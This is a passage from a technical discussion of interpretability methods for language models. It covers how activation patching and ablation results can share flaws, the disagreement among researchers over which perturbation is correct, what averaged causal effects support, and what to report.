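Agreement among three perturbations is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to produce the same error. Suppose each one supports a false finding 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will support it 0.8% of the time. If half of each one's errors come from a flaw that affects all three at once, all three will support it about 10% of the time.

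| Perturbations that agree | Flaw they may share | A test that avoids or reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation and noise | Both can create activations unlike those in normal use | Use values from another ordinary prompt |
| Mean and resample ablation over one task's prompts | Both keep whatever is constant across the task | Use zeros, or a mean over general text |
| Several name swaps in one template | All keep the rest of the sentence | Use other templates |
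| Any patches to one component at a time | None tests two changes together | Patch two components together |

The last flaw is easy to miss because it doesn't depend on the replacement value. Kadu and colleagues show that two mechanisms can both fit every single-component result. Suppose component B copies component A's value unless the researcher overwrites B, and both are 0 in the clean run. If a and b are the values of A and B, one hypothesis is that the output is a + b, and the other is that it is a + b + a(b − a).

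| Patch in the clean run | a | b | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 2, and B copies it | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Single patches in this run only produce values where a = 0 or b = a, and the extra term is zero in both cases. The problem grows with the number of components. If the connections are linear and the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or less, single patches leave 3 of the 10 dimensions of the mechanism space undetermined for two components, and 40 of 56 for five.

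Real connections are not exactly linear, and in all 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches gave at least some evidence about every mechanism of this kind. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the extra term was over ten times larger when the researchers patched both components.

They then tested whether this mattered in the indirect object circuit. They measured a name mover head's effect, changed an S-Inhibition head, and measured the effect again. In the median run, the effect typically changed by 2.6% of its usual size, and the largest change was 17.4%. The changes were also small in all eight sentence templates of a follow-up on 24 new prompts. Single-patch results therefore seem to combine well for these heads. However, the researchers set the name mover's output themselves, so the test doesn't cover the S-Inhibition heads' main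 role in the published circuit, which is to change what a name mover writes. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those effects were too close to the numerical error.

### Why a true finding can fail some tests

Requiring every perturbation to agree would reject many true findings. If each of five independent tests detects a real component 85% of the time, all five will detect it only 44% of the time.

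Some failures are systematic. Restoring a component can fail to reveal its role if it works only alongside another component, and removing it can fail to reveal its role if it has a backup. Resample ablation misses a component whose output is constant.

It is better to require that the results match predictions made in advance. If a head tracks only the position of the answer, patching should have an effect when "John and Mary … John" becomes "John and Mary … Mary", because the answer moves from second place to first. It should have no effect when the prompt becomes "Mary and John … Mary", because the answer changes from Mary to John but stays in second place. An effect in the second case would count against the claim.

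### Whether one perturbation is correct

Researchers disagree about whether there is a correct perturbation that would settle these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a second, realistic prompt in most situations. Their argument has four steps:

1. An activation can carry many facts at once, such as that the text is English and that the landmark is the Colosseum.
2. To find out which fact a component carries, a researcher should change that fact and keep the others fixed.
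3. The replacement should stay close to the model's normal activations, since later layers may react unpredictably to anything else.
4. A matched prompt does both better than zeros, an average or noise.

The best argument for this view is that a perturbation can test a very specific question. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the components that determine which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. Setting a component to zero could not separate this selection from the rest of the recall.

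Li and Janson object mainly to the fourth step. Someone has to invent a matched prompt for each task, the choice is subjective, and a broad behaviour may have no suitable match. The replacement also keeps some information about the input. Heimersheim and Nanda can reply that the method is meant to keep everything except the chosen difference fixed. That is a good answer, but it means a matched prompt measures the importance of that difference, not of the whole component.

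Li and Janson want to measure the whole component, and argue for a single value:

1. A component's importance is how much worse the model would match its own original predictions without it.
2. Only that component's value should change.
3. The replacement should carry no information about the current input.
4. If two replacements meet these conditions and one does more damage, the extra damage comes from the replacement and not from the loss of the component.

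The importance score should therefore use the constant that does the least damage. An advantage of this view is that it gives one answer for any component and task, and nobody has to design prompts.

But the first step requires choosing how to judge a constant. Li and Janson compare the altered model's predictions with the original model's, whereas Mueller and colleagues fitted their constants to predict the correct text. If a head makes the model worse, the two methods can find different "optimal" constants, because Li and Janson's method penalises any change in the model's predictions, while Mueller and colleagues' method favours a constant that improves them. The third step is also weaker than it sounds, because a constant fitted to a task can supply information that all the task's prompts share.

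Miller and colleagues take a third view, that the perturbation partly defines the task:

1. A researcher judges a circuit by how well it performs a task when the rest of the model is ablated.
2. Whatever information the ablation leaves in place is available to the circuit for free.
3. The ablation therefore determines how much of the work the circuit has to do.
4. Without an ablation, a set of prompts doesn't determine one correct circuit.

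Their best evidence is the compiled model described earlier, where zero and resample ablation give different circuits even though the whole program is known.

Li and Janson's fourth step suggests a reply. A constant fitted separately at each token position could supply the missing positional information in that model without hurting its performance. By their measure, the disputed connection would then be unimportant, and performance would drop under zero ablation only because zero is a bad replacement value. Miller and colleagues could answer that someone may want the circuit to include the source of the positional information. Both sides would then agree about how the model works and disagree only about what to measure.

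A more serious problem with the third view is that it can be used to excuse any failure. If a circuit fails under a new ablation, its discoverer can say that the new ablation defined a different task. To prevent this, the researcher should state before the test what information the ablated model will still have. This is possible if the ablation uses a matched prompt, a mean over stated prompts or zeros, but much harder if it uses noise.

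With that condition, the third view seems right. Patching from a matched prompt shows which difference a component carries, and replacing its output with an optimal constant shows how much the variation in that output matters. Neither test can substitute for the other, but both are more informative than a perturbation whose effect on the model nobody can describe.

### What an average effect supports

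Whichever perturbation is used, the result is usually an average over many prompts. Joshi and colleagues use three levels of causal claim to explain what such an average supports. The first is association, where two things occur together. The second is intervention, where changing one thing changes the other. The third is counterfactual, and concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Patching and ablation give evidence for intervention claims.

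One of their examples is patching head 9.6 in the indirect object task. A large average effect supports the claim that intervening on this head changes the model's behaviour under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish any of these further claims:

| Further claim | Why the average is not enough | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The head is necessary | Other components may be able to do the job | Ablate it alone and together with possible backups |
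| The head is the mechanism | Another set of components may have the same effect | Test alternatives of a stated kind |
| The result holds for similar prompts | The average covers only the tested prompts | Test new templates and subjects |
| The result holds for every tested prompt | Effects can differ or cancel out | Report the spread across prompts |

An average rise of 0.5 in the logit difference could mean a rise of 0.5 on every prompt, or a rise of 2 on half of them and a fall of 1 on the other half.

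Joshi and colleagues are stricter about counterfactual claims than seems necessary. They ask what a model would have answered to "The Eiffel Tower is in" if its layer 5 activation had taken the value from "The Colosseum is in", and they say patching can't answer this without a further model of how the hidden variables interact. But as Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine the network's output, so running the patch on that prompt gives the answer. Joshi and colleagues' warning does apply to claims about concepts, such as what the model would have answered if it had not recognised a landmark, because nobody knows exactly which activations would have been different.

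They also checked how often papers use language stronger than their evidence. Of 186 claims in 50 papers, about 53% could be read as overstated. Typical cases described patching results with the word "encodes" or as "the circuit". The share fell to 47% when they excused phrases that may be only conventional, such as "the circuit".

A language model made the original judgements, with some human checking. When seven language models repeated them from fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is a rough estimate. Joshi and colleagues treat agreement among these models as a check on consistency, not proof that the judgements are right, because the models may have learned the same biases from similar training data. Perturbations that share a flaw can likewise agree on a wrong result.

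### What to report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | The operation, its strength, and what information it leaves in place |
| Reference data | Which prompts supplied the average or replacement values, and how many |
| Tokens | Which tokens the researcher corrupted and at which positions the researcher patched |
| Metric | The formula, and whether averaging came before or after any division |
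| Direction | Clean values into the corrupted run, corrupted values into the clean run, or both |
| Seeds | The number of seeds and prompt sets, and the spread between them |
| Families tried | Every perturbation family, including those that gave no effect |
| Worst result | The lowest score, and the perturbation that gave it |

The metric needs particular care. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They suggest calculating several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. They also warn that a circuit can appear complete because it leaves out the heads that lower the score, and consider this problem unsolved.

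The choice of metric can matter more when the perturbation is strong. In Asiaee's image classifier, three metrics gave scores between 0.94 and 0.99 under mild interventions. Under the strongest, two of them gave 0.67 and 0.58, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

Lin and Liu would add a numbered list of assumptions. For activation patching, they name three: the circuit includes every path that matters, the patch doesn't activate a dormant path, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. They ask researchers to test each one, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or state what result would count against it. The list is useful because a high score doesn't test these assumptions.

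The invented result for head A shows what this means in practice. An overstated version would be "Head A is the mechanism that detects repeated names." A version that the evidence could support is longer:

> In GPT-2 small, head A contributes to the model's response to a repeated name on 500 prompts from 15 templates. We replaced the second mention of the name with an unrelated name, then restored the head's clean output at that token. This raised the logit difference by 0.7 on average (range 0.6 to 0.8 across five prompt sets). The rise was 0.8 with noise on the same token and 0.1 with a swap that kept a repeated name, where we had predicted little or no effect. Among the tests we expected the head to pass, the lowest result was 0.3, from replacing the head's output in the clean run with its average over 1,000 prompts without a repeated name. We did not test whether other heads can make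 the same contribution.
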